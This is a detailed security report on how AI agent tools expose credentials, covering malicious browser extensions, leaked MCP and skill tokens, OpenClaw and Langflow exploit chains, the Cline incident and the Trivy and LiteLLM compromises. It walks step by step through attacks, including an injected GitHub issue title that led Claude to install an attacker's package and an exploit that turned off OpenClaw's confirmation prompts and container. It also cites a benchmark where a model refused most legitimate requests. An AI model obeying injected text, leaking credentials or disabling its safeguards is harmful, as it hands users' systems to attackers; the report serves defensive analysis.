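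The objection is much weaker for an extension that can run only on claude.ai. The user agreed to let it change one website, but ClaudeBleed gave it access to their mail, documents and source code on other sites. Chrome's site-by-site permissions are meant to prevent this.

The objection fails for local files, the camera and commands on the computer, because browsers deliberately keep these from extensions, even those with access to every website. A backdoor that a malicious extension installed through Dispatch would also stay on the computer after the user removed the extension and expected the problem to be over. Google fixed the Gemini flaw and paid for the report, so it evidently did not think that a malicious extension made the flaw irrelevant.

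Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, argues that companies have been treating mistakes in the code, which vendors can patch, and the authority an agent has while it works, which patches don't change, as one problem. An assistant that can read a user's mail remains worth hijacking after each patch, so the risk also depends on how many people have an extension that could try to hijack it.

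### How common malicious extensions are

Attackers have repeatedly got extensions onto large numbers of computers, and some of those extensions were already reading conversations with AI models.

Analytics Insight's *ChatGPT & DeepSeek Users Targeted in Massive Chrome Extension Data Breach* describes two Chrome extensions that the firm OX Security found. They copied the name and appearance of a genuine AI sidebar from the company AITOPIA. They worked as users expected, but in the background they collected users' conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek and information about their browsing. Together they had about 900,000 installations, and the Chrome Web Store listed about 600,000 users for the more widely used one on 31 December 2025.

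Urban VPN Proxy is a more worrying case because it was an established product. In December 2025, the firm that found ShadowPrompt reported that this free extension, which had more than six million Chrome users and a "Featured" badge from Google, was copying conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. The code was added in a July 2025 update. People already using the extension as a VPN received the update automatically, so checking the extension carefully before installing it would not have protected them.

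Malicious extensions kept appearing in 2026. In August, Cubbins (2026) reported in *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords* on a group of Chrome and Edge extensions that disabled security controls, injected malicious code into pages and stole saved logins. Unit 42 reports that criminals have also bought or hijacked legitimate extensions, then sent malicious versions to existing users. Attackers could also exploit a security flaw in a genuine extension.

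These cases are good evidence that the precondition is realistic. Urban VPN's extension could read conversations on Claude's website, which is nearly the access that ClaudeBleed and the simulated click require. The OX Security cases are weaker evidence, because those extensions stole conversations from ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which does not show that they could run on claude.ai.

Installation counts overstate the number of people at risk from any one of these flaws. A victim must have both the malicious extension and a vulnerable assistant. The worst outcomes also require the victim to have turned on Dispatch or "Act without asking". Nobody has published a count of people who meet these conditions. The harvesting extensions copied what was on the page, which doesn't require an assistant. The Hacker News describes both BragJack and the Dispatch attack as demonstrations with no known victims.

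Assistants can also make the precondition more likely. In some cases Microsoft observed, browsers with built-in agents downloaded look-alike AI extensions without the user's explicit approval. Microsoft attributes this to the extensions' convincing names and descriptions.

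## How agent software exposes its tokens

In the inbox example, only the framework had to store the token. Real agent software often makes more copies, which can end up in a configuration file, an environment variable, browser storage, a cookie, a log or the model's context, and a thief needs only one copy.

### Configuration files and environment variables

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Programs called MCP servers provide the tools, and users list these servers in a configuration file, often with the API keys the servers need. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) attributes this habit to popular setup guides, whose examples put API keys directly in the file. A developer who follows such a guide and then publishes the project on GitHub also publishes the keys.

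Coding agents can also save keys without the user noticing. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks to run a command and the user chooses "allow always", it saves the exact command, including any password or token in it, to a settings file in the project folder. The AI security company Lakera found some of these files in packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. npm does not exclude the files by default. Some held tokens for publishing npm packages, which a thief could use to release a malicious version of someone else's software.

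According to the code security company Corgea, several Langflow flaws published on 29 October 2026 left credentials for other services readable in flows that users shared or exported. Version 1.12.9 fixes them.

Thieves also take these files directly from people's computers. Hudson Rock, a firm that tracks password-stealing malware, reported an infection in which the malware copied a victim's OpenClaw folder, including the gateway token, the private key that identified the device, and the agent's memory files. The malware collected files with promising names and was not designed for OpenClaw. By contrast, the npm package described in OSV's *MAL-2026-5717* (2026) specifically read Claude Code's credential files and uploaded them.

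Developers often use environment variables to keep keys out of files, but an agent normally passes these variables to the programs it starts. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that attackers who reached VulnCheck's Langflow decoys through another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, asked for environment variables and secret keys.

### Web addresses and browser storage

OpenClaw's macOS app used to open the agent's control page with the gateway's token and password in the web address. Browsers keep addresses in their history, and servers often log them. According to GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026), the page then saved the token in localStorage, where any script running on the page could read it and where it remained after the user closed the tab.

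OpenClaw's developers fixed this in version 2026.3.7, released in March. CVELogic's *OpenClaw's dashboard leaked gateway auth material via browser URL/query and localStorage* (2026) explains that the app now puts the token after a # sign in the address, a part that browsers do not send to the server. The address no longer contains the password. The page keeps the token in memory only while the tab is open, and deletes copies that older versions saved.

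In July 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* described a leak in which the model could set where OpenClaw sent its gateway credentials. The destination had to be on the same machine, so an attacker who controlled the model through a prompt injection would also have needed a program listening there.

### Logs and the model's context

A skill is a package of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular task. Developers publish skills in online marketplaces, much like browser extensions. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that most accidental leaks in skills happened because developers printed a token while debugging, then forgot to remove the line.

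Agent frameworks add a script's printed output to the model's context, so a printed token that would normally appear only in the developer's terminal or a log also reaches the model. One Google Workspace skill printed both its access token and its refresh token this way. Anyone who could question the agent, or inject text into something it read, might get the model to repeat the tokens.

Other skills tell the model to handle secrets directly. *280+ Leaky Skills*, by researchers at the security company Snyk (2026), describes an email skill that has the agent save its API key in memory and give the user an inbox address containing the key. A shopping skill has the agent put the user's card number and security code into a command. The framework then sends these details to the model's provider and may log them. A safer script would read the key itself and print only the result, so the model would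 have no key to reveal.

Models do not reliably protect the credentials they can access. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested whether phishing messages could make agents disclose them. When the task told the agent to log in somewhere, leak rates ranged from 19.9% to 76.7% depending on the model. Without that instruction, the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, mainly because the model refused far more requests, including 88.3% of legitimate ones, up from 6.6%.

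### How common the leaks are

Several research teams counted exposed secrets in 2026. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) studied the code of MCP servers, while the other teams looked at configuration files and skills.

| Source | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian | MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 | Scanned for secrets and tested whether they worked | 24,008 different secrets, of which 2,117 worked |
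| Lakera | About 46,500 npm packages | Looked for Claude Code's settings file and inspected it | 428 files, of which 33 held credentials |
| Snyk | All 3,984 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace | Automated scan | 283 skills (7.1%) |
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 skills, a random tenth of the SkillsMP marketplace | Code scan, test runs with fake credentials, and review by three people | 520 skills (3.1%) |
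| Kraishan | 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry | Code scan, with a sample checked by hand | 99 servers (0.69%), or about 0.26% after correction |

Kraishan's correction shows how far a scanner can overcount. He checked 42 of the findings about insecure secrets by hand and judged only 16 to be real. Applying that proportion to all 99 servers gives:

99 × 16/42 ≈ 38 servers

Snyk's report gives no error rate for its scan, and the company sells the scanner, so the 7.1% figure is less certain than the precise count makes it seem.

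Chen and colleagues' figure is better supported because they ran the suspicious skills and then reviewed 1,427 of them, clearing 907. Of the remaining 520, 83 were built to be malicious. They also report that 466 skills leaked credentials in normal use. That seems too high because, by their own classification, 237 of the 520 leaked in at most one of three ordinary test runs and were caught mainly when the researchers planted hostile text.

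Kraishan's low rate is compatible with GitGuardian's large count. A well-written MCP server has no key in its published code because each user supplies their own, and GitGuardian searched the files where users put those keys. GitGuardian does not say how many files it searched, so readers cannot calculate a rate from its count. None of these studies measures how often thieves used the exposed credentials.

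Kraishan also estimates that about 0.54% of servers take a caller's token and pass it on to another service. If someone else hosts such a server, the user's token passes through a computer that the user does not control.

### Why one server holds so many credentials

An agent that can read mail, update a sales database and deploy code needs a credential for each, and an agent framework may run dozens of agents. The framework has to store the real tokens because its agents must present them to services such as Gmail, whereas a website can store just a hash of a password because it only needs to check what the user types. Langflow encrypts its stored credentials, but the server must be able to decrypt them. Obsidian Security's *CVE-2025-34291* points out that an attacker who takes over the server can easily decrypt them too.

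One break-in can expose many systems. GitGuardian's researchers found a path traversal flaw in Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers. The flaw exposed a token that let them run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers. The credentials in AgentCorruption similarly covered a whole region.

Those were demonstrations, but criminals have also stolen tokens from another product that held them for many customers. According to Obsidian Security, attackers in the Salesloft-Drift incident used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from about 700 organisations' Salesforce accounts.

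Developers' computers and build servers accumulate credentials too. GitGuardian analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through npm packages and stole secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 of the secrets still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting it from one file would have left copies elsewhere. The attack did not search agents' memory folders, and GitGuardian thinks the real totals are higher.

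Keeping credentials together can be reasonable. GitGuardian recommends a secrets manager, a program that stores many credentials and gives them out as needed. A secrets manager can do this without reading strangers' emails or running Python that users write, but an agent server often does both in the same place where it keeps its keys.

### OpenClaw: a link that sent the token to a stranger

OpenClaw's control page connects to the gateway, and once the user has logged in, the browser stores the gateway's token. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains how a link could make the page give that token away:

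1. The page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it and saved the address without checking it.
2. As soon as it loaded, the page connected to that address without asking the user.
3. The page included the stored token in its connection request, as it would for the real gateway.

An attacker could put their own server's address in the link and receive the token. The victim did not have to click the link, because a malicious website could open it for them. The error was sending one gateway's token to another. Storing each token with its gateway's address and sending it only there would have prevented this leak while still letting users change gateways when they needed to.

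If the gateway was on a public address, the attacker could now log in. Most people run OpenClaw on the loopback address, but the attacker could still reach it through the victim's browser, which was on the same machine as the gateway.

The same-origin policy normally stops a page from reading replies from another origin, but it does not cover WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so that a page and a server can exchange messages. The browser sends the server the page's origin, and the server must accept or reject the connection. OpenClaw's gateway accepted any origin, so the attacker's page could connect to it from inside the victim's browser and log in with the stolen token. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's advisory, confirms that loopback gateways were vulnerable because "the victim's browser acts as the bridge".

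The token's scopes then let the attacker control the safeguards. OpenClaw normally asks for confirmation before running a dangerous command, and users can confine commands to a container, but anyone with an administrator's token can change both settings. The depthfirst researcher turned off the confirmation prompts, moved command execution out of the container and ran a command directly on the computer, without exploiting a flaw in the container.

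OpenClaw's developers fixed the leak in version 2026.1.29, in which the user must confirm a new gateway address before the software connects to it. The advisory lists every earlier version as vulnerable, while depthfirst lists versions only up to 2026.1.24-1, so it is safer to follow the advisory. Neither source mentions a new origin check on the gateway. Without one, a website that got the token some other way could still use it.

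The flaw described in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) has a severity score of 8.8. The entry includes CISA's assessment from 3 February, which recorded a published demonstration but no attacks.

### Langflow: a website that could request fresh tokens

Attackers have exploited CVE-2025-34291, a Langflow flaw that also works through the victim's browser. The attacker's website makes Langflow issue new tokens, so it doesn't need to steal a stored one.

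When a browser sends a request to a site, it usually attaches that site's cookies, and it may do so even if a different site triggered the request. A hostile page can therefore make a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended, which is called cross-site request forgery (CSRF). Developers can limit CSRF with a cookie's SameSite setting. "Strict" withholds the cookie from requests that other sites trigger, "Lax" makes an exception mainly when the user follows a link, and "None" allows the cookie on all such requests.

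CSRF alone lets an attacker trigger an action but not read the reply, because the same-origin policy blocks access to it. Some sites need to share data across origins, so cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) lets a server list other origins whose pages may read its replies and state whether their requests may include cookies. By default, Langflow allowed every origin and allowed cookies.

Obsidian Security's researchers initially thought this was harmless. The cookie with the access token was set to Lax, and recent versions of Langflow usually also required an API key or a token in the request's header, which browsers do not add automatically. But the cookie with the refresh token was set to None, and it was all that Langflow required to issue new tokens. The attack worked like this:

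1. A user who is logged in to Langflow visits the attacker's website.
2. The site makes the user's browser ask Langflow for new tokens, and the browser attaches the refresh-token cookie.
3. Langflow sends back a new access token and a new refresh token, and its CORS settings let the attacker's site read them.
4. The site uses the access token to submit code to Langflow's code checker, which runs it.

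The checker is the same one exploited in CVE-2025-3248. Langflow's developers had fixed that flaw by requiring a login, which this attack supplied. The attack also worked on servers inside a company's network, because the requests came from an employee's browser.

Corgea lists three protections, any of which would have stopped the attack. The browser could have withheld the cookie, Langflow could have refused the unknown origin, or the refresh request could have required a secret value available only to Langflow's own page. Obsidian Security would prefer to send the refresh token in a header, which would prevent forged requests. But the page's scripts would then have to handle the token, so an attacker who got code into the page might steal it.

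Obsidian Security reported the flaw on 29 July 2025. Langflow 1.6.0, released in September, let operators choose safer CORS settings but kept the vulnerable defaults, apparently because stricter ones might break installations that split Langflow across two sites. When the researchers published on 5 December, the defaults were still vulnerable in the latest version, 1.6.9. Version 1.7.0 fixed them.

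CrowdSec's *CVE-2025-34291 Exploited in the Wild* (2026) dates the first observed attacks to 23 January 2026, seven weeks after the flaw was published. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34291 Detail*, CISA did not list the flaw until 21 May, nearly four months later. Ctrl-Alt-Intel linked the flaw to MuddyWater. Investigators may struggle to trace such attacks because, as Corgea notes, the server's logs often record the victim's address.

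### Where shorter token lifetimes would have helped

A shorter lifetime helps when a thief finds a token late, but not when they use it at once.

| Leak | Would a shorter lifetime have helped? |
|---|---|
| Keys in public configuration files, npm packages or exported flows | Yes. The files may stay public for years. |
| Credential files copied by malware | Partly. A token might expire before the thief used it, but OpenClaw's device key would still work. |
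| Environment variables on a compromised server | Little. An intruder who is still there can read the replacements. |
| Tokens in web addresses or browser storage | Yes, for old copies. A script on the page could still use a current token. |
| Credentials the model chose to send to a local program or a phishing site | Little, if the recipient used them at once. |
| Tokens in logs or the model's context | Yes, for old logs. An injected prompt could still extract a current token. |
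| Tokens passed on by an MCP server | Partly. It would limit how long the server's operator could reuse them. |
| OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253 | No. The attack took milliseconds. |
| Langflow, CVE-2025-34291 | Not for access tokens, since the attacker got a new one. The refresh token lasted up to a week, and a shorter limit would have left fewer users exposed at any time. |

GitGuardian retested publicly leaked secrets of all kinds that it had found working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Many API keys have no expiry date, so they work until someone revokes them.

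Expiry also doesn't protect against theft of a signing key, like the one that let Attias forge an n8n session. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes a flaw in how Langflow served profile pictures. It let anyone read the key that signs Langflow's login tokens without logging in. Between 19 and 31 August 2026, CrowdSec saw 275 addresses send requests that matched the attack, though it is unclear how many succeeded. Upgrading to version 1.7.1 fixes the flaw but leaves a stolen key valid.

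## The Cline incident, from issue title to unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent. Developers use it as a code editor extension, which has over five million installations, or as a command-line program installed from npm. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of the command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed or updated it also got a second agent, OpenClaw, that they had not asked for.

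The thief probably obtained the token through a prompt injection in the title of a GitHub issue, although nobody has proved this. Adnan Khan had described that route in *Clinejection* eight days earlier, after trying for more than five weeks to warn Cline privately.

### A model with a shell read every issue title

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an automatic job to their GitHub repository. Whenever someone opened an issue, the job started Claude to analyse it and respond. Any GitHub user could trigger the job, which inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt and gave Claude tools for running shell commands, editing files and fetching web pages.

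Khan tested the job on a copy of the repository, writing an issue title that said Claude had to install a certain software package before it could continue. Claude installed the package in every attempt. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, so the attacker's code would run before Claude could inspect it.

The agent did not need a shell to sort issues, but Cline concedes in its *Post-mortem* that the settings amounted to giving every GitHub user a shell on the machine that ran the job. Other projects run similar agents, and attackers target them too. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found 43 attacks in hidden text in GitHub issues and pull requests. More than half were aimed at agents that maintainers use for sorting, review or builds.

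### From the sorting job to the nightly release

The sorting job had no publishing tokens. Those were in a separate job that released a test version of Cline every night. But the two jobs shared a build cache, which stores files such as downloaded dependencies so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. On GitHub, every job that runs on a repository's main branch can read and write the same cache, even if its developers never set it up to use one.

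An attacker could use the cache to get from one job to the other:

1. The injected title makes the model run the attacker's code in the sorting job.
2. The code fills the cache with junk. GitHub deletes the least recently used files once the cache exceeds 10 GB, so the genuine dependencies disappear.
3. The code saves altered dependencies under the names that the nightly job will look for.
4. The nightly job starts at about 2 a.m. UTC, loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code, which can now read the publishing tokens.

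The second step is necessary because nobody can overwrite a cached file, and the sorting job did not have permission to delete one. GitHub used to remove excess files only once every 24 hours, which made this kind of attack much harder. On 20 November 2025, a month before Cline added the sorting job, GitHub began removing them immediately.

Willison (2026) points out that both jobs used the same name for their stored dependencies. Different names would not have helped much, since an attacker who controls one job can save files under any name.

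### Why the job's limited permissions did not contain the attack

Cline had sensibly restricted some of what the sorting job could do. The job ran on a temporary machine, and its GitHub token let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. The only valuable secret directly within reach was the Anthropic API key used to call the model. These limits seem to have worked, because Cline later checked every change to its main branch and found no unauthorised ones.

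But the limits covered only what the job could do with its GitHub token, so they did not stop it from writing files to the cache. The nightly job then ran those files as if they were its own dependencies. This made the nightly job a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because a stranger could choose the code it ran while it held the publishing tokens.

A team can judge what an injected agent can reach only by following its output into every job that later uses it. Khan advised keeping caches out of any job that handles publishing credentials, which adds a few minutes to each build.

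### Nightly tokens that could publish production releases

Cline's production release job did not load files from the cache, but this was not a useful barrier because the nightly tokens could also publish production releases.

Cline distributed its editor extension through the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Both registries issue tokens per publisher rather than per extension, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and production extensions. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline released the nightly and production versions of its command-line program as a single package.

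Cline told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, which had reduced the exposure. However, the approval was part of Cline's own release process, so someone with a token could skip it by sending a package straight to the registry. Khan recommended publishing nightly versions under a different name, from a different account, with tokens that work only there.

### Seven weeks of warnings

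| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the sorting job. |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email. |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan sends three more messages and gets only a ticket number in reply. |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue on Cline's repository with an injection in the title. |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly jobs fail in a way that suggests someone has tampered with the cache. |
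| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the job within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials. |
| 10 February | Khan forwards an anonymous warning that stolen credentials still work. |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old tokens. |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Someone publishes the unauthorised version, 2.3.0. |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0. |

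According to GitLab's copy of Cline's advisory, Cline deprecated version 2.3.0 seven minutes after releasing 2.4.0, so the total exposure was about eight hours.

Cline left the flaw open for 39 days after Khan's first report, then removed the job in half an hour. If Cline had removed it in the first three weeks of January, the injection attempt of 28 January would have had no job to target. Cline has since told Khan that its response time was "unacceptable".

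Khan's public post prompted Cline to fix the flaw. By the time of the unauthorised release eight days later, the sorting job no longer existed and Cline had stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache. If the thief used this route, they must have taken the token before Cline closed the route on 9 February, so the timing of the release doesn't show that the post led to the theft.

Khan's testing may have helped the attacker, though. Khan ran the tests on a public copy of the repository, so anyone watching Khan's GitHub accounts could have read the test titles from 2 January onwards.

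### The token that Cline failed to revoke

On 9 February, Cline replaced its tokens for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. For npm, its staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active.

Cline's team checked npm's token-management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, and concluded that they had finished. The page did not list the exposed token. Cline has not explained why, but npm's records suggest a reason. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) noted that the unauthorised release came from an npm user account called clinebotorg, and the organisation's page may not have listed tokens that belonged to a user account. Trying to use the exposed token would have been a better check, because npm would have accepted it.

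The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline through the private report on GitHub. Cline said it had already replaced the OpenVSX token, so that part of the claim was probably wrong or out of date, but the npm token still worked.

Cline replied on 11 February that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and the old ones were "revoked and no longer valid". Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes this as a second credential rotation. Cline's later correction mentions only the rotation of 9 February, so Cline may have repeated its earlier conclusion on 11 February without testing anything.

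In the same reply, Cline said it had compared all 41 npm versions released during the exposure with its source code and found nothing wrong. This was evidence that nobody had misused the token yet, but it did not show whether the token still worked. After the unauthorised release, Cline told Khan that it should have investigated the warning more carefully "rather than treating our rotation as complete".

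### A harmless package

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* compared the unauthorised version with the previous one and found that the thief had changed only one file, updating the version number and adding a script that installed the latest OpenClaw. The Cline program itself was identical.

Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, considers OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly because it can run commands, read credentials and keep running in the background after a restart. It can do these things once someone has set it up, but Plate found that the script installed OpenClaw without starting its background service, and an LWN reader pointed out that OpenClaw does nothing useful without an API key for a model. Likhith also mentions CVE-2026-25253, the flaw that leaked OpenClaw's gateway token, but the script installed the latest version, which already had the fix.

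Plate therefore rates the impact as low and compares the attack to a prank. Cline's advisory also rates the severity as low. Both ratings are fair for what happened on users' computers, but the same script could have run any command, including one that copied the credentials of every developer who installed the package.

The figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from Likhith's company, StepSecurity. Plate's data offer a rough check. npm recorded 418,545 downloads of Cline in the 30 days up to 17 February, and at that rate eight hours would bring:

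418,545 × 8 / (30 × 24) ≈ 4,650

The estimate is therefore about what ordinary demand would produce, and it counts downloads, not people. Automated builds also download packages, and one developer may install the same version several times. The headline of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), taken from another company's blog, treats every download as a separate computer. Some computers certainly ran the script, because Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

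StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. The release came from a user account and lacked the signed build record that earlier versions, published by Cline's automated GitHub job, had included. Developers still kept downloading it for more than seven hours.

### How the thief got the token

Cline confirms that the sorting job was vulnerable, that it left the npm token active, and that someone used that token on 17 February, but it has not established how that person got the token. The post-mortem describes only what an attacker could have done, and SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. The Hacker News overstates the evidence when it describes Khan's chain of steps and says this is exactly what happened.

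The best evidence for the injection route is the issue of 28 January. Its author closed it about five minutes after opening it and changed the title to "user error". GitHub no longer shows the issue, but Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered it from GH Archive, an independent record of public activity on GitHub. The issue's original title closely followed one of Khan's tests. The account that opened it had a name similar to that of GitHub's automation service, and Khan denies owning the account. In an update quoted by the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan also denies having tested openly on Cline's repository.

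The nightly jobs began failing three days later. A cleanup step stopped without producing any output, which rarely happens in normal use but is a known side effect of Cacheract, a tool Khan had published to demonstrate cache attacks. The npm release job, which held the npm token, failed in the same way.

Bargury's first note on the case, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, calls the issue the confirmed entry point. The archived issue proves that someone tried an injection on the real repository, but not that it worked. No published log shows Claude following that title or the nightly job sending the token to anyone. The account's owner deleted the scripts that would have run, and Bargury could not recover them. No public evidence connects the account to the anonymous email or to the release.

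The injection route is still the most likely explanation. The token could have leaked another way, such as from a maintainer's laptop, but that would not explain the injection attempt or the strange failures in the jobs that held the tokens.

If the thief went through the nightly job, they probably also had the tokens for the editor extension and could have sent an update to millions of developers at any time until 9 February. Cline checked every extension release from 21 December to 17 February and found no unauthorised ones. That restraint fits Bargury's view that the attacker was a bug hunter. A day or so earlier, the same account had tested a repository that New Relic, a software company, had set up for bug hunters. But releasing a package to thousands of strangers goes well beyond normal bug hunting, and the motive is unconfirmed.

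### What Cline changed

Cline removed the AI sorting job and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. It also stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. Either change would have blocked the attack path Khan described.

Cline now publishes to npm only through a method that needs no stored token. According to Likhith and Plate, it already used this method for its normal releases but had left token publishing enabled, so the thief could still publish with the old token.

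When Cline replaces a credential, its staff must now test that the old one has stopped working instead of relying on a management page. The company also said it was setting up a formal process for handling security reports, with deadlines, and hiring outside firms to audit its build system.

Khan had recommended separate publishers for Cline's nightly and production extensions, but Cline's list of changes does not include them. Unless Cline has made that change since, a token stolen from the nightly extension job could still be used to publish a production release.

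## Why replacing a stolen token can fail to shut an attacker out

The usual advice after a theft is to rotate every credential the thief could have read. Rotation ends the thief's access only if several assumptions hold, including that the old token stops working. That assumption failed at Cline, where staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the stolen one active. Rotation also failed to stop attackers at Trivy, a security scanner, and they went on to steal credentials from the many projects that used it. Vulnerability records describe three flaws in OpenClaw that show other ways rotation can fail.

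### Only the owner receives the new token

Trivy is an open-source program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build their code, often through trivy-action, a ready-made step for GitHub Actions. More than 10,000 GitHub workflows refer to trivy-action, according to *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026).

On 27 February 2026, an attacker used a pull request to run code in one of Trivy's build jobs. Proulx's firm, BoostSecurity, had identified the job as vulnerable three months earlier. The job had access to the project's secrets, and the attacker's code read them from the machine's memory. One was a token for aqua-bot, the GitHub account that Aqua's automation uses. At least 33 workflows across Aqua's repositories relied on this token, and it could apparently write to several of those repositories. In the maintainers'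 timeline, as Robert reports it, misuse of the token began the same day, and the attacker deleted Trivy's releases on 1 March.

Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and rotated its credentials. Proulx first wrote that Aqua had never replaced the aqua-bot token, but corrected this after Adnan Khan, who had found the Cline flaw, pointed to failures in the project's job history. Six scheduled jobs in a row failed between 28 February and 1 March before they started working again. That would happen if someone cancelled the old token and took a day and a half to supply the new one.

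In its advisory, reproduced in GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), Aqua admits that its credential rotation "was not atomic". It replaced the credentials over "a few days" rather than all at once. During that time, the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new ones.

Suppose a thief has copied a project's GitHub token, which can edit its build jobs, and the Docker Hub password that those jobs use to publish software. GitHub does not display stored secrets such as the password, but it passes them to the jobs, so anyone who can edit a job can make it send them elsewhere. If the staff replace the password on Monday and the token on Wednesday, the thief can use the old token on Tuesday to get the new password. Neither of the credentials first stolen then works, but the thief can still publish on Docker Hub with the new password.

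Replacing the GitHub token first would have prevented this. But no order is safe if each credential gives access to the other, because the thief can use the old credential that still works to read the first replacement. In that case, the staff have to revoke both old credentials before they store either new one.

### The attacker returns to Trivy

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attacker used aqua-bot to change what thousands of other projects would run. Developers usually choose the version of a GitHub Actions step by naming a tag, such as 0.34.2, which is a label that points to a particular state of the code. Someone with sufficient access can move a tag to different code. The attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags in trivy-action to malicious code, along with all seven tags in a related installation step. They also published a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4.

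Projects that named an affected tag ran the new code without changing anything themselves. The code searched the build machine for passwords, cloud credentials and access tokens, and sent them to a web address that resembled Aqua's. It then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. The malicious Trivy release was available for about three hours, and the altered trivy-action tags for about 12 hours.

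The attacker also interfered with the response. Proulx reports that aqua-bot deleted the public discussion of the February theft, and that 47 automated accounts then filled a replacement discussion with generic praise within 12 seconds.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the discovery and containment of the attack to about 20:38 UTC that evening. On 22 March the attacker returned, published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. The advisory attributes the Docker Hub releases to separately stolen credentials for that service. They may have come from the 19 March build, because Proulx lists a Docker Hub token among the secrets the attacker's code could read while it ran. Legit Security's *The Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* also mentions a service-account token that worked in two of Aqua's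 GitHub organisations.

The same build exposed a signing key that Aqua had used since 2019 to prove that some of its Linux packages were genuine. Proulx found that Aqua had not replaced this key when it replaced the aqua-bot token. Someone who stole the key could sign their own package even after Aqua changed every access token.

Aqua only later completed what the March rotation was meant to do. In the closing statement *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, the maintainer itaysk (2026) announced a full credential reset and wrote that all previously issued credentials were "no longer valid".

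### What Aqua has established about the return

Aqua gives two different explanations of how the attacker kept their access. Its advisory says the attacker may have stolen new credentials during the rotation, and Snyk reports a similar statement from the Trivy team. But the timeline on Aqua's blog attributes the attacker's return to "still-valid credentials" that an incomplete rotation had missed. If so, the same assumption failed as at Cline. Microsoft (2026) describes the February incident as "not fully remediated", which fits either explanation.

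The job history gives some support to the idea that the attacker stole new credentials. If Aqua replaced the aqua-bot token by 1 March, an attacker who could still act as aqua-bot on 19 March probably had the replacement or another credential for the same account. But no published log shows anyone stealing a new token, and Aqua states in its advisory only that this "could have" happened. When Proulx corrected the article, he still called it an open question how the attacker got back in.

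Under either explanation, Aqua needed to disable every credential the attacker might have had before creating new ones, and then check whether the old ones still worked.

### How the theft reached LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets programs call more than a hundred language models through one interface. Some agent frameworks install it automatically, so people can have it on their computers without choosing it.

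On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, someone uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. A second, 1.82.8, followed soon afterwards. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that both were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malicious versions searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a domain that did not belong to LiteLLM. Users of the company's official Docker image were unaffected because it pinned its components to specific versions.

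*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's founders (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes the likely route. The company scanned its code with Trivy but had not pinned the scanner to a specific version, so its build system could automatically install a malicious release. The scan ran in the same environment as the jobs that published LiteLLM, where the publishing credentials were stored as environment variables. A compromised scanner could therefore read a publishing token it did not need.

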